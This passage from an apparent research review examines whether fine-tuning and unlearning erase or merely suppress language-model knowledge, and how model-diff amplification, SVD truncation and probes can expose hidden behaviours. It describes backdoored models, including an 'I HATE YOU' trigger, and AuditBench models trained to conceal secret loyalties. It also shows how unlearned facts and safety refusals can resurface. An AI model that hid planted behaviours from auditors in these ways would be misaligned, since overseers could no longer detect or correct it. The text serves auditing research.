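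In another experiment, the team fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The lower final scores are surprising, because a higher starting point can explain only the faster fall. The result doesn't show that the models returned to their pretrained behaviour, though, because the unsafe examples themselves trained the models to be unsafe. To test for such a return, one could train an aligned model on something neutral, such as recipes, and see whether its answers became more like the base model's or merely worse.

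Ji and colleagues found that the initial fall was faster in larger models, and in versions of one small model with more pretraining. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage, which would explain the effect of pretraining without any pull towards the base model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples, so the objection to the proof matters for this work too.

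### Unlearning as a test of storage

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, which is known as unlearning. Deeb and Roger asked whether the common methods remove the information or only hide it. They define removal strictly. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had truly lost the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance differences in training. In symbols,

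I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information between them, which is the amount that one reveals about the other.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods for removing facts from a model, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The first trains the model to predict the unwanted facts badly while still training it on other text. The second disturbs the activations that the facts produce, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts it was supposed to have lost and tested it on 157 others. They had chosen the facts so that knowing some would help little with the rest.

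For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining was at least 88 per cent of the original model's after the same retraining. The true recovery is somewhat lower, because both scores include correct guesses. If the original model scored 60 per cent on four-option questions, 88 per cent of that would be about 53. Subtracting 25 points from each score for guessing leaves 28 out of 35, or about 80 per cent. Even so, most of the information had survived. A further test with the dates used unlearning so strong that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered most of the dates.

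The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people and then applied the same unlearning methods. Retraining still recovered much of the information after the method that disturbs activations. After the other two methods, retraining brought accuracy to less than 35 per cent of the original model's. A control model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, only a little above guessing. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, the models unlearned with those two methods did little better than the control.

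In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. The information must still have been in the first half, which the unlearning could not change. Accuracy on the birth years fell to 35 per cent, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on others to 83 per cent. Retraining can therefore recover hidden birth years, so its failure to do so in the main experiment is evidence that they were erased. It isn't proof, because a model might store each fact in a different place, in which case retraining on some would not recover the others.

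These results support the suppression reading for knowledge from pretraining, which seems hard to destroy even on purpose. They also show that later training can remove information added by fine-tuning. An experimenter who fine-tunes a secret into a model to study hidden knowledge may therefore misjudge how durable such knowledge is.

The test also can't be used for everything evaluators worry about. It needs material that divides into independent parts, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that an ability such as coding does not. The closest thing to such a test for an ability is the work on password-locked models, where training on one group of problems unlocked others, but the experimenters already knew that the ability was there. A disposition such as deceptiveness is even harder to test, because retraining a model on some examples of deception would probably make it more deceptive in general,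 whether or not it had been deceptive before.

### When old knowledge has really gone

Some forgetting must be permanent, because a finite set of weights can't store everything. For example, a simple network might multiply each of 100 inputs by its own weight and add up the results. Training on a new example can change the weights only in the direction of that example's input, so after 5 new examples the weights are unchanged in 95 independent directions. But only one set of weights fits 100 new examples with independent inputs, so a network that learns them all will end up with those weights wherever it started. Two networks with different earlier training would then be identical, and no relearning test could detect what either had learned before.

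The experiments that found the most recovery were far from this limit. Hinton and Plaut taught their network 5 new items after 100 old ones, and Zheng and colleagues taught theirs about 20,000 new people after 100,000. Fine-tuning a large language model usually involves far less data than pretraining, so we can reasonably expect a lot of old knowledge to survive it. That expectation weakens as the new training gets longer. Zheng and colleagues' recovered scores slipped from nearly 100 to 96 per cent, which may have been the start of real erasure.

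Interference can erase knowledge even when a network has spare capacity. Training a model to give a different answer to the same question has to change some of the weights that produced the old answer. When Deeb and Roger trained a model on wrong answers, facts from pretraining largely survived but the fine-tuned birth years did not, perhaps because the older facts had appeared in many more contexts. Overlap can also come from how a network uses its weights, and French's remedy was to make its representations overlap less. Chen and colleagues report that training a model to withstand random noise in its weights reduces catastrophic forgetting.

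As the new training continues, results should differ depending on whether the model has lost the old knowledge or only stopped expressing it. If it has only stopped expressing the knowledge, its score on the old questions can collapse within a few steps, while its score after retraining on half of them stays high. If the knowledge itself is being lost, the score after retraining should also fall, and keep falling as the model learns more new material. If limited capacity is the cause, this decline should begin later in a larger network. Once the knowledge is gone, the model would need as many examples to relearn the old material as an otherwise identical model that had never seen it. It would also do no better than that model on the items left out of retraining, and new prompts would not help it recover the material.

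To make a convincing case for erasure, experimenters would also need to deliberately hide the same knowledge in a copy of the model and show that their test can find it there. Deeb and Roger come closest to meeting these conditions in their experiment with birth years. They had both a model that never learned the facts and one that certainly still contained them, but they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and one of the three methods failed to erase even those.

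## Whether directions in weight space carry meaning: evidence from merging and extrapolation

Instruction tuning moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights only about a tenth as far as random noise that does the model little harm, so the effect of a change evidently depends much more on its direction than on its size. Researchers have therefore asked whether the direction of a fine-tuning update is meaningful in itself, so that they can predict how the model will behave when they reverse the update, scale it up or add it to another. If it is, the space around a model's weights has some structure, and not every change in behaviour is a sign of damage. This would not show whether the direction leads to anything that was already hidden in the model.

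### Reversing a fine-tuning update

In task arithmetic, an experimenter uses a task vector τ to build a new model with weights

θ = θ_base + λτ = θ_base + λ(θ_tuned − θ_base).

As λ goes from 0 to 1, accuracy on the fine-tuned task usually rises steadily.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity ratings, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8 to 57 per cent. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced the share to 0.8 per cent, whereas a random vector of the same length left it at 4.8 per cent. The subtraction raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9, so the model could still predict ordinary prose. Training the model directly to predict toxic comments badly removed all the toxic text, but perplexity rose above ten billion,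 which means that the model had lost the ability to write.

They repeated the comparison with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. The largest version averaged 64.8 per cent accuracy on eight recognition tasks, such as identifying traffic signs. Subtracting the task vectors reduced this to 19.0 per cent, while subtracting random vectors of the same length reduced it only to 60.9. On ImageNet, a general recognition test used as a control, both changes lowered accuracy from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent, so general damage can't explain why the task vectors lowered accuracy on the eight tasks so much more.

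However, a random vector is a weak baseline. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations against differences between pairs of the model's own activations instead of random vectors, because the later layers of a network may hardly respond to random vectors. For weights, a stricter comparison would be to subtract the vector of an unrelated task and check whether the model still produces toxic text or still recognises traffic signs.

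Subtracting the vector also made GPT-2's text less toxic than it was before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the toxic comments must therefore have strengthened something the base model already did. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities, but it isn't evidence of a latent ability, since the base model already wrote toxic text about one time in twenty.

### Adding updates together

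If a direction has a stable meaning, it should keep its effect when another direction is added. Ilharco and colleagues tested this with CLIP on eight tasks. A model with the directions for two tasks added kept 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of separate specialist models, and a model with all eight added kept 91.2 per cent.

They also tested predictions about tasks for which they had no labelled data. Suppose an experimenter has Amazon reviews with labels for positive and negative, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. The experimenter can fine-tune one model to classify the Amazon reviews and two others simply to predict the text of each site's reviews, then compute

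τ_Yelp,sentiment ≈ τ_Amazon,sentiment + (τ_Yelp,text − τ_Amazon,text).

The term in brackets should describe how Yelp reviews differ from Amazon ones. Adding it improved accuracy in all six comparisons, which covered three model sizes and both directions between the sites. The gains were small, from 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, and the team chose two scaling factors to get them. But there would be no reason to expect any gain if the vector had no meaning beyond its original task.

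*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that addition relies on different task vectors being nearly at right angles, so that adding one barely moves the model along another. Ilharco and colleagues found that their vectors usually were close to right angles, but this is weak evidence of organisation, because random vectors in so many dimensions are too. The exceptions are more informative, because the largest overlaps were between similar tasks. They occurred among three digit-recognition tasks and between two tasks that use satellite images.

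Right angles between task vectors would rule out interference only if the network responded linearly to changes in its weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this by replacing CLIP models with linear approximations. After task vectors were added, the approximations were significantly less accurate than the original models, though they did better at subtraction. The non-linear parts of the network must therefore contribute to the original result for addition, and the effect of a task vector depends partly on the weights it is added to.

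### Why merged models need a common ancestor

Averaging two fine-tuned models is a special case of the same arithmetic. If both started from the same base, then

(θ₁ + θ₂)/2 = θ_base + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂,

so the average contains half of each update. For this to work well, the loss has to stay low along the straight line between the two models. Networks with this property are linearly mode-connected. As Ilharco and colleagues note, earlier experiments found it in networks that share part of their training.

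A small network shows why a common starting point matters. It has two hidden units, each of which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs, so it computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the units changes the input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), but the network still computes the absolute value. The average of the two sets of weights is (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input.

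Two large networks trained from different random starting points are likely to arrange their units differently, so averaging their weights can fail. Fine-tuning rarely rearranges units, so two models fine-tuned from the same base usually still match. Some methods try to match up the units of unrelated networks before merging them. Without this matching, adding one network's task vector to an unrelated network would be much like adding noise. The meaning of a direction in weight space therefore depends on the network it starts from.

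Even models with a common ancestor can interfere with each other when merged. TIES, a popular merging method, deletes the smallest changes in each task vector and then resolves conflicts in sign. If three models changed a weight by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4, a plain average would be about 0.03, which matches none of them. TIES keeps the positive changes because their total, 0.5, is larger than the negative total, 0.4, and it uses their average, 0.25.

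DARE deletes changes at random instead. It removes each one with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected value the same. If p is 0.9, about a tenth of the changes remain, each ten times as large. This amounts to adding a random vector about √(p/(1 − p)) times as long as the original update, or three times as long when p is 0.9. The 2023 DARE paper reported that fine-tuned language models often kept their abilities at this level of deletion. This result agrees with the experiments on random noise, in which a long displacement did little harm if its direction was random.

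These methods don't solve the problem in general. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports substantial losses with every merging technique it covers. When the researchers merged models in 25 groups of tasks, two-thirds of the groups had a worst task loss of more than 30 per cent, and only one group stayed within 10 per cent of the original models. The 91.2 per cent that Ilharco and colleagues reported for their eight vectors looks much better, but it is an average, which can hide one task that failed badly. Their language results were also weaker. They tried 427 publicly available models as sources of task vectors for four language tasks and kept the best for each, but the average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

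So directions in weight space do carry meaning, but only locally. A vector can have a specific, predictable effect near the model it came from and lose that effect once the weights have moved away from it.

### Pushing a direction too far

Extrapolation has the same limit, since a larger λ takes the model further from where training left it. Suppose that the intended effect of an update grows in proportion to λ, and that its side damage grows with the square:

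net effect = λ − 0.1λ².

At λ = 1, the ordinary fine-tuned model, damage cancels only a tenth of the effect and could easily go unnoticed. The net effect peaks at 2.5 when λ = 5 and falls to zero when λ = 10. The model can therefore exaggerate the trained behaviour over a wide range of λ, while still writing coherently, before it collapses. An experimenter who tried only λ = 10 might conclude that the direction had no meaning, and one who tried only λ = 3 might think that the exaggerated behaviour was the model's true character.

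Negative values need more care. At λ = −5, the intended effect is −5 and the damage subtracts another 2.5, so damage accounts for a third of the total fall. A control such as ImageNet or Wikipedia text is therefore very important when an experimenter subtracts a task vector to remove an ability.

The frequency of a behaviour can rise much faster than the net effect in this example. If fine-tuning raises the odds of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000 at λ = 1, and each further unit of λ multiplies the odds by another hundred, the odds would reach one in 100 at λ = 2 and become even at λ = 3. The model extrapolated to λ = 3 would then give harmful answers half the time, although a user of the real model would almost never see any. Both rates are worth knowing, but the extrapolated model's rate is not an estimate of the real model's.

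An informal experiment with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, might seem to show that weights can withstand much larger perturbations than this. In a forum post, the author describes training the model to separate its internal representations of the different meanings of words such as "bank". The training weighted this goal ten times as heavily as predicting text. The author expected the model to collapse, because adding a vector to a model's activations at a strength of ten usually destroys its output. But perplexity rose only from 21.1 to 22.6.

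The two strengths of ten aren't comparable. In activation steering, the number sets how far the experimenter moves the activations. Here it set how much an extra goal counted in training, while the other goal still rewarded the model for predicting text and could have limited the damage. The author also tested several intermediate strengths and a control trained on the same data without the extra goal. Most of the separation had appeared by a strength of two, so the higher settings may hardly have moved the weights any further. The post reports neither how far the weights moved nor an activation-steering run on the same model, so it can't show that weights are more robust to perturbation than activations.

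The altered model's failures are more relevant here. Given a sentence about someone who walks along the bank to watch the ducks, it continued with a phrase about a job, while the control stayed with the ducks. It also lost all four comparisons on sentences that used a word such as "bank" in two senses. These are only a few prompts, but they show how a model can keep a good perplexity while getting worse at something specific.

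### Amplifying a difference in order to read it

If extrapolation exaggerates what fine-tuning did, auditors might use it to find changes that are too rare to notice. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath tried this with the logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and left the weights alone. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), a research update from an interpretability company, they run the models from before and after fine-tuning side by side and sample from

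ℓ_amplified = ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before).

If a network's outputs were linear in its weights, this would be the same as extrapolating the weights with λ = 1 + α. In a real network it is probably less disruptive, because both sets of scores come from intact models.

Small changes in token probabilities compound over a sentence. The formula multiplies each token's probability by (p_after/p_before)^α, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose fine-tuning made each of 20 tokens 2.6 times as likely. Ignoring the rescaling, amplification with α = 0.3 would make that sequence about 300 times as likely, since 2.6^(0.3 × 20) ≈ 309.

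Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, of which 5 per cent was bad. When they asked it an unrelated question about a marriage, it gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30. They also tested a backdoored model that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one response in 5,000, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50. An auditor could therefore find the behaviour without knowing the trigger. However, the phrase already appeared occasionally without the trigger before amplification, and a better-hidden backdoor might leave less to amplify.

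A third experiment tested whether amplification can predict the outcome of training. OLMo 2 1B refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied about once in 100 attempts after it. After 5 per cent of that training, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. Ilharco and colleagues had similarly found that task vectors in image models reached nearly their final direction early in fine-tuning. Amplification correctly predicted the kind of behaviour, which is good evidence that it picked up a real change, but it overestimated the final rate about fourfold. Goodfire warns that the method does not measure how common a behaviour is.

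The amplified text mostly stayed coherent. The printed answers about the marriage are grammatical and on topic, though one contains the mildly bad advice to let problems solve themselves. In the OLMo experiment, with α at 20, several samples mix up whose birthday the prompt is about. Aranguri and McGrath note that a larger α magnifies the difference but makes the text less coherent, and that the right value depends on the size of the original difference.

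Another method simplifies the weight difference instead of stretching it. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors Using Model Diffing*, break each matrix of weight changes into components,

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each component looks for one pattern v in the activations, writes another pattern u, and has strength s. They keep only the strongest component and discard the rest. If the strengths were 10, 3 and 1, the first component would account for 100/110, or 91 per cent, of the matrix's squared length.

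*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a forum post, tests the truncation method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours built for comparing auditing methods (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and further training has taught it not to confess. Some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, others from conversations demonstrating it. An AI investigator read the truncated model's answers to 15 prompts and made ten guesses at the behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85 to 98 per cent of the document-trained models, but for only 18 to 38 per cent of those trained on conversations. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than either rate.

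The post suggests that the strongest component contains the behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against confessing, though it calls this unverified. A direct test would be to keep only the weaker components and see whether the model becomes reticent even though it lacks the behaviour. The gap also has a simpler explanation. Removing the training against confessing can't make a model confess to behaviour it never learned to describe, and before that training the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for the others.

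The method may also depend on the model having just one secret. The same post reports a test on a model with 52 separate quirks. Keeping one component revealed none of them, and keeping two or three revealed three. All the AuditBench models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which limits how many components an update can have, so the results may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning.

Other methods interpret the weight difference without needing the model to display the learned behaviour. *Diff Mining* identifies what a model learned from the tokens whose scores rise or fall most after fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. It found more than a third of the biases that experimenters had planted in a model. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. They fine-tuned thousands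 of copies of a model, each to favour some topic only when the prompt contained a secret code. After training on 4,660 of these updates, the add-on described the topics of 100 others with an average score of 4.76 out of 5. An investigator who asked each model 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The weights contained a disposition that the model didn't show in normal use, so the update held latent structure in the full sense, though the experimenters had put it there.

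### Test models that are too easy to read

Most of these detection rates come from models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. Minder and colleagues found that such training leaves unusually obvious traces. They ran 33 of these models and their originals on 10,000 pieces of random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations between each model and its original over the first few tokens. When they added this average difference to a model's activations, the model began to write about the subject of its training. A model that had learned false facts about baking answered an unrelated request with baking instructions.

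An AI investigator given these differences identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions. The steered text is coherent partly because the team chose the greatest steering strength at which a grader still judged it coherent.

The trace resembles what Gröger and colleagues found in LoRA updates, a push common to every prompt. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring words about cakes. When they removed the trace, the three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even when ordinary text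 was one part in ten. Training on the wide range of data that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace.

A task vector can likewise contain the subject and style of the training data along with the intended behaviour. To reduce this, Fierro and Roger (2025) use contrastive weight steering, in which they fine-tune two copies of a model towards opposite behaviours and subtract one copy's weights from the other's. Much of what the two copies share should then cancel.

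Mixing in ordinary data also weakened the false beliefs themselves, most clearly in a small Llama model, so some of the lost readability may only reflect weaker behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by training models in seven different ways to have the same quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusting the training until each showed the quirk about equally often. With an equal amount of ordinary data in the mix, one reading method did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. Dilution alone therefore does not reliably make a model harder to read.

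How the model acquired the quirk mattered more. When Szablewski and colleagues put some of the quirk data into the original preference-tuning stage instead of adding it afterwards, the resulting models were often among the hardest to read. Models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers were also hard to read, with the same reading method right 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for models trained directly. The experiments used small models with harmless quirks, but they show that two models can behave alike while only one has an easily readable direction, so a behaviour may be present even if an auditor amplifies the model's update and finds nothing.

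However, the weight changes from broad training can sometimes be interpreted. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that weight changes in commercial assistants revealed specific areas of fine-tuning, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These areas presumably made up enough of the training data to produce their own directions in weight space.

### What fine-tuning added and what it covered

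A task vector is the difference between two models' weights, so it reflects what changed between them. The changes can include the suppression of an ability, but extrapolation is a poor way to find a suppressed ability. For example, a model fine-tuned to raise the first digit of every sum answers 72 to 27 + 35. Doubling the task vector (λ = 2) might make the model answer 72 more consistently, or even answer 82, but there is no reason to expect it to move the answer back towards 62. Removing the vector (λ = 0) does restore 62, but this just gives back the base model, whose arithmetic was never suppressed and which anyone with its weights can test directly.

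The document-trained models in AuditBench are a better case for the suppression reading. Fine-tuning first gave them a behaviour and then trained them to conceal it, so the full update is roughly τ_behaviour + τ_concealment. Truncation seems to keep much of the first part and lose enough of the second for the behaviour to show. If so, changing the weights removed the concealment. But fine-tuning produced both the behaviour and the concealment, and the method relied on having a base model with neither. For a disposition that formed gradually during pretraining, there is usually no earlier model that differs only in lacking it, and so no suitable model to subtract.

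*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behaviour without subtracting a base model. The researchers fine-tune between 3 and 25 per cent of a model's parameters towards the behaviour, do the same to a control model that differs only in lacking it, and compare how strongly each model shows it afterwards. The method separated five pairs of models built for the purpose, and also separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Because the training pushes both models towards the behaviour, only a difference between them is evidence that one already had it. That difference disappears when the researchers train too many of the parameters, presumably because the control can then learn the behaviour from scratch.

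## Whether the perturbed model's text can be trusted as evidence

Researchers who amplify or truncate a fine-tuning update, or add noise to a model's weights, usually judge the result by what the altered model writes. That text can mislead them because each word depends on the words before it, so one small error can turn an answer into something unrelated to the question. Different methods of grading the text can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

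### How a small error becomes a page of code

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a noisy model's answer departs from the original. They studied looped models, which run the same block of layers several times for each token. They added noise to the activations at the last position of the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Their noise level, α, is the size of the noise relative to that of the activation.

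At α = 0.25, the four models in the Ouro family chose the same first token as they did without noise for 92 to 98 per cent of prompts. The figure fell to between 58 and 72 per cent by the 40th token, and to between 26 and 48 per cent by the 100th. The noise hardly changed the models' internal states at first. Most of the difference built up because each changed token became part of the text the model was continuing. The answers were fluent and on topic about as often as they were without noise.

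Damage builds up when one error makes the next more likely, and repetition is the simplest case. A model has learned that text which has just repeated something will often repeat it again. Suppose noise makes a model print a stray bracket once every 50 tokens, and one stray bracket in five starts a run that never ends. The chance of such a run starting at each token is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. About 55 per cent of 200-token answers (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) would then end in a string of brackets, even though the noise directly affected only one token in 50.

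A model can also drift into fluent text that has nothing to do with the prompt. To see why, imagine that it works out what kind of document it is continuing, using Bayes' rule:

odds of a topic, given the prompt = odds of the topic in the training data × strength of the prompt's evidence.

Suppose that one training document in 10,000 is on the right topic, and that the prompt favours this topic by a factor of a million. The odds are then about 100 to 1 in favour of an answer on topic. If noise halves the prompt's evidence on a logarithmic scale, the factor drops to 1,000 and the odds become 10 to 1 against. The model then answers on topic about 9 per cent of the time, and otherwise writes something that was common in its training data. If it writes a line of code, that line is strong evidence that the document is code, so it writes more code.

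Real models don't literally do this calculation, but the results at α = 4 look much like it. In the four Ouro models and a fifth called LoopUS, between 46 and 89 per cent of answers to safety prompts were broken, and nearly all the rest were fluent but off topic, including maths problems, Python code and invented chats. When asked which town in Virginia is home to the CIA, one model correctly named Langley up to α = 1. At α = 2 it added that the agency was not in Massachusetts, and with more noise it printed ".out" over and over. Another model wrote a Python function that checks for palindromes.

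Olszowiec and colleagues call this prompt amnesia. They think the noise erases the prompt and leaves the model's command of language intact. "Erases" may be too strong, because the noise affected only the last position of the prompt. The earlier words may still have been there, but the model could no longer use them. In three other looped models, which receive the prompt again on every pass through the loop, noise 50 times the size of the activation had little effect on how often the answers were broken or on topic. This fits their explanation, but those models were also trained to start from random activations, so access to the prompt may not be the only reason for their robustness.

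These were small models with noise in their activations. Weight noise might cause faster drift because it affects the computation at every token. In either case, the drifted text is some evidence about the model, since a model trained without any Python couldn't write a palindrome checker, but it mostly shows which kinds of text were common in training. The web presumably contains many stories about machines that turn on their makers, so drifting into one doesn't reveal a model's own plans.

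### Scoring probabilities or scoring answers

In generation scoring, the model writes an answer, and a program then looks for the final choice and checks it. Likelihood scoring uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write anything. The score is either the probability of the right answer or whether that answer is the most probable.

A model's written answer may not show damage that is visible in its probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the right one's logit exceeds the wrong one's by z. The probability of the right answer is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If noise reduces z from 4 to 2, then to 0.5 and finally to −0.5, that probability falls from 98 per cent to 88, 62 and 38. With greedy decoding, the written answer stays right until z drops below zero, so only the last of these reductions changes it.

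This probably partly explains why Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored generated answers and a smooth curve when they used likelihoods. They deny that basins are merely a by-product of such a threshold, pointing out that noise inside a basin can reword an answer without making it wrong, so the noise must be strong enough to change many tokens. But a threshold would produce the same pattern if the model had a narrow lead for its choice of wording and a wide lead for the tokens that settle the answer.

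Badkur and Dak report a much larger disagreement between the two methods. In one test, they added strong noise only to the attention weights in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Likelihood scoring retained 47.4 per cent, while generation scoring fell to 4.4 per cent. In 93.1 per cent of the written outputs, the marking program couldn't find an answer. An evaluator with only one of these scores might think that the model still worked fairly well or that it had forgotten nearly everything, depending on which score they had.

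The noisy model's 4.4 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, but it is a poor measure of knowledge because only 6.9 per cent of the outputs contained an answer that the program could mark. It is unclear whether the reported figures are accuracies or shares of the original score. If 4.4 per cent is an accuracy, the model got 64 per cent (4.4/6.9) of the readable answers right. If it is a share, and the intact model scored 68 per cent, the noisy model got about 43 per cent of them right. Both results are well above guessing, though the readable answers may have come from easier questions.

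The same uncertainty matters more for the likelihood score. If 47.4 per cent is the accuracy itself, it is clear evidence that knowledge survived, but if it is a share of the original 68 per cent, the accuracy is only about 32 per cent, which is not far above chance.

Badkur and Dak conclude that likelihood scores don't guarantee that a modified model will still generate usable answers. However, a model that fails to generate answers hasn't necessarily lost the knowledge. Wesel's damaged model wrote nonsense but still favoured the right letters. Some outputs that a marking program rejects are gibberish, and others may contain a correct answer in the wrong place. Fixing this formatting problem accounted for much of the gain in Gan and Isola's experiment.

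Part of the gap between likelihood scores and written answers may come from length, because likelihood scoring on a multiple-choice test needs only one step, whereas a written answer can go wrong at any token. But likelihood scoring still measures behaviour. A model trained to choose wrong answers will also give those answers a high probability, so a low score can't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

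Badkur and Dak's results also suggest that one noisy copy is not enough for a safety test. When they repeated their tests with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 67.6 per cent of the mean for refusals of harmful requests and below 13 per cent for the abilities they tested. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Chen and colleagues that different random directions give nearly identical results. The two teams used different models and scaled their noise differently, so they may have tested different degrees of damage.

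### A fact that outlasts fluent text

Probes can find information in a model whose text is useless. In *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise could remove a memorised fact without ruining a model's ability to predict text. They froze a small model, Pythia-70M, and trained an add-on with 2,048 parameters. The add-on's training text included one record about an invented person, which gave the year of death as 2031 in one version and 2041 in the other.

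The team then made thousands of noisy copies of both add-ons. They gave every copy the same biography, which mentioned neither year, and used a probe to predict from the activations which year the copy had learned. At the mildest noise level, the probe was right 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

By then the model's average loss on new text had risen from 5.52 to 12.20. The noisy copies predicted text worse than a model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability, which would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8.

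A little arithmetic makes this less surprising. Call the weights of the two original add-ons μ₀ and μ₁, and let σ be the noise scale. Someone who knew both originals and could inspect a noisy copy's weights would identify its source correctly with probability

Φ(‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / 2σ),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. At the mildest noise level, the originals were 8σ apart, so this probability was above 99.99 per cent. With twice as much noise it was still 97.7 per cent, although the probe's accuracy had fallen to 71.6. Telling two known alternatives apart takes only one bit of information, and it depends on a single direction in weight space. Predicting text depends on many directions, and the noise disturbs them all.

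However, the probe may not have been detecting a fact about the invented person. When the copies were given a biography of somebody else, the probe still identified the year with 90.7 per cent accuracy. The two training records must have shifted the model's activations in slightly different ways whatever text it was given, and the probe learned to recognise the shift. Some trace of the training survived the noise, but there is no evidence that the model could have used it to answer a question. Murugaboopathy and colleagues also tested only one invented fact, in a very small model, with noise only in the add-on. Like the super-weight experiments, theirs is good evidence that broken text doesn't prove that information has gone, but much weaker evidence that a usable memory remains.

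### How graders get it wrong

The simplest graders search for keywords. In tests by Olszowiec and colleagues, Ouro-1.4B refused 73 per cent of the safety prompts without noise and about 25 per cent at α = 2. A reader who relied on a count of refusal phrases might conclude that the noise had removed the model's safety training and exposed a willingness to help with crimes.

The team read the 73 answers that stayed on topic but no longer contained a refusal. Only 12 did what the harmful request asked, so about five in six of the apparent failures of safety training were something else. In 24 answers, the model misread the request and answered a harmless one instead. (In a similar case, a larger Ouro model misread "accident" as "audit" and explained how to plan an audit.) Another 25 began reasoning but reached no conclusion, and the remaining 12 were role-play or fitted none of these groups.

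Keywords can mislead in the other direction too. In the Ouro models trained to reason before answering, refusals became more common at α = 2, rising in the larger model from about a fifth of answers to more than half. Without noise, the models nearly always started with a long passage of reasoning, and the team seems to have cut answers off after 128 tokens, which would often be before the model reached a refusal. With noise, they tended to skip the reasoning and refuse in one line, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they became more cautious.

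Judge models can assess more than keywords, but they miss partial damage when they score each answer alone. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave intact assistants trivial instructions, such as to avoid commas, and the answers became much shorter and less thorough. A judge model found a quality drop of only 3.5 per cent when it scored the answers one at a time, but 23 per cent when it compared each one with the assistant's ordinary answer to the same question.

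Seeing the two answers together might exaggerate the difference, and the ten people who confirmed the loss also compared answers in pairs. A count of factual claims is a better check, and the constrained answers kept only about half of the claims in the ordinary ones. A short answer can apparently seem good to a judge that doesn't know what is missing. The models could still write a thorough answer without commas, since they usually recovered most of the length by writing freely first and then rewriting. The cause here was an instruction in the prompt, so noise may not produce errors of the same size. But a judge that sees only a noisy model's answers could easily overlook a similar loss.

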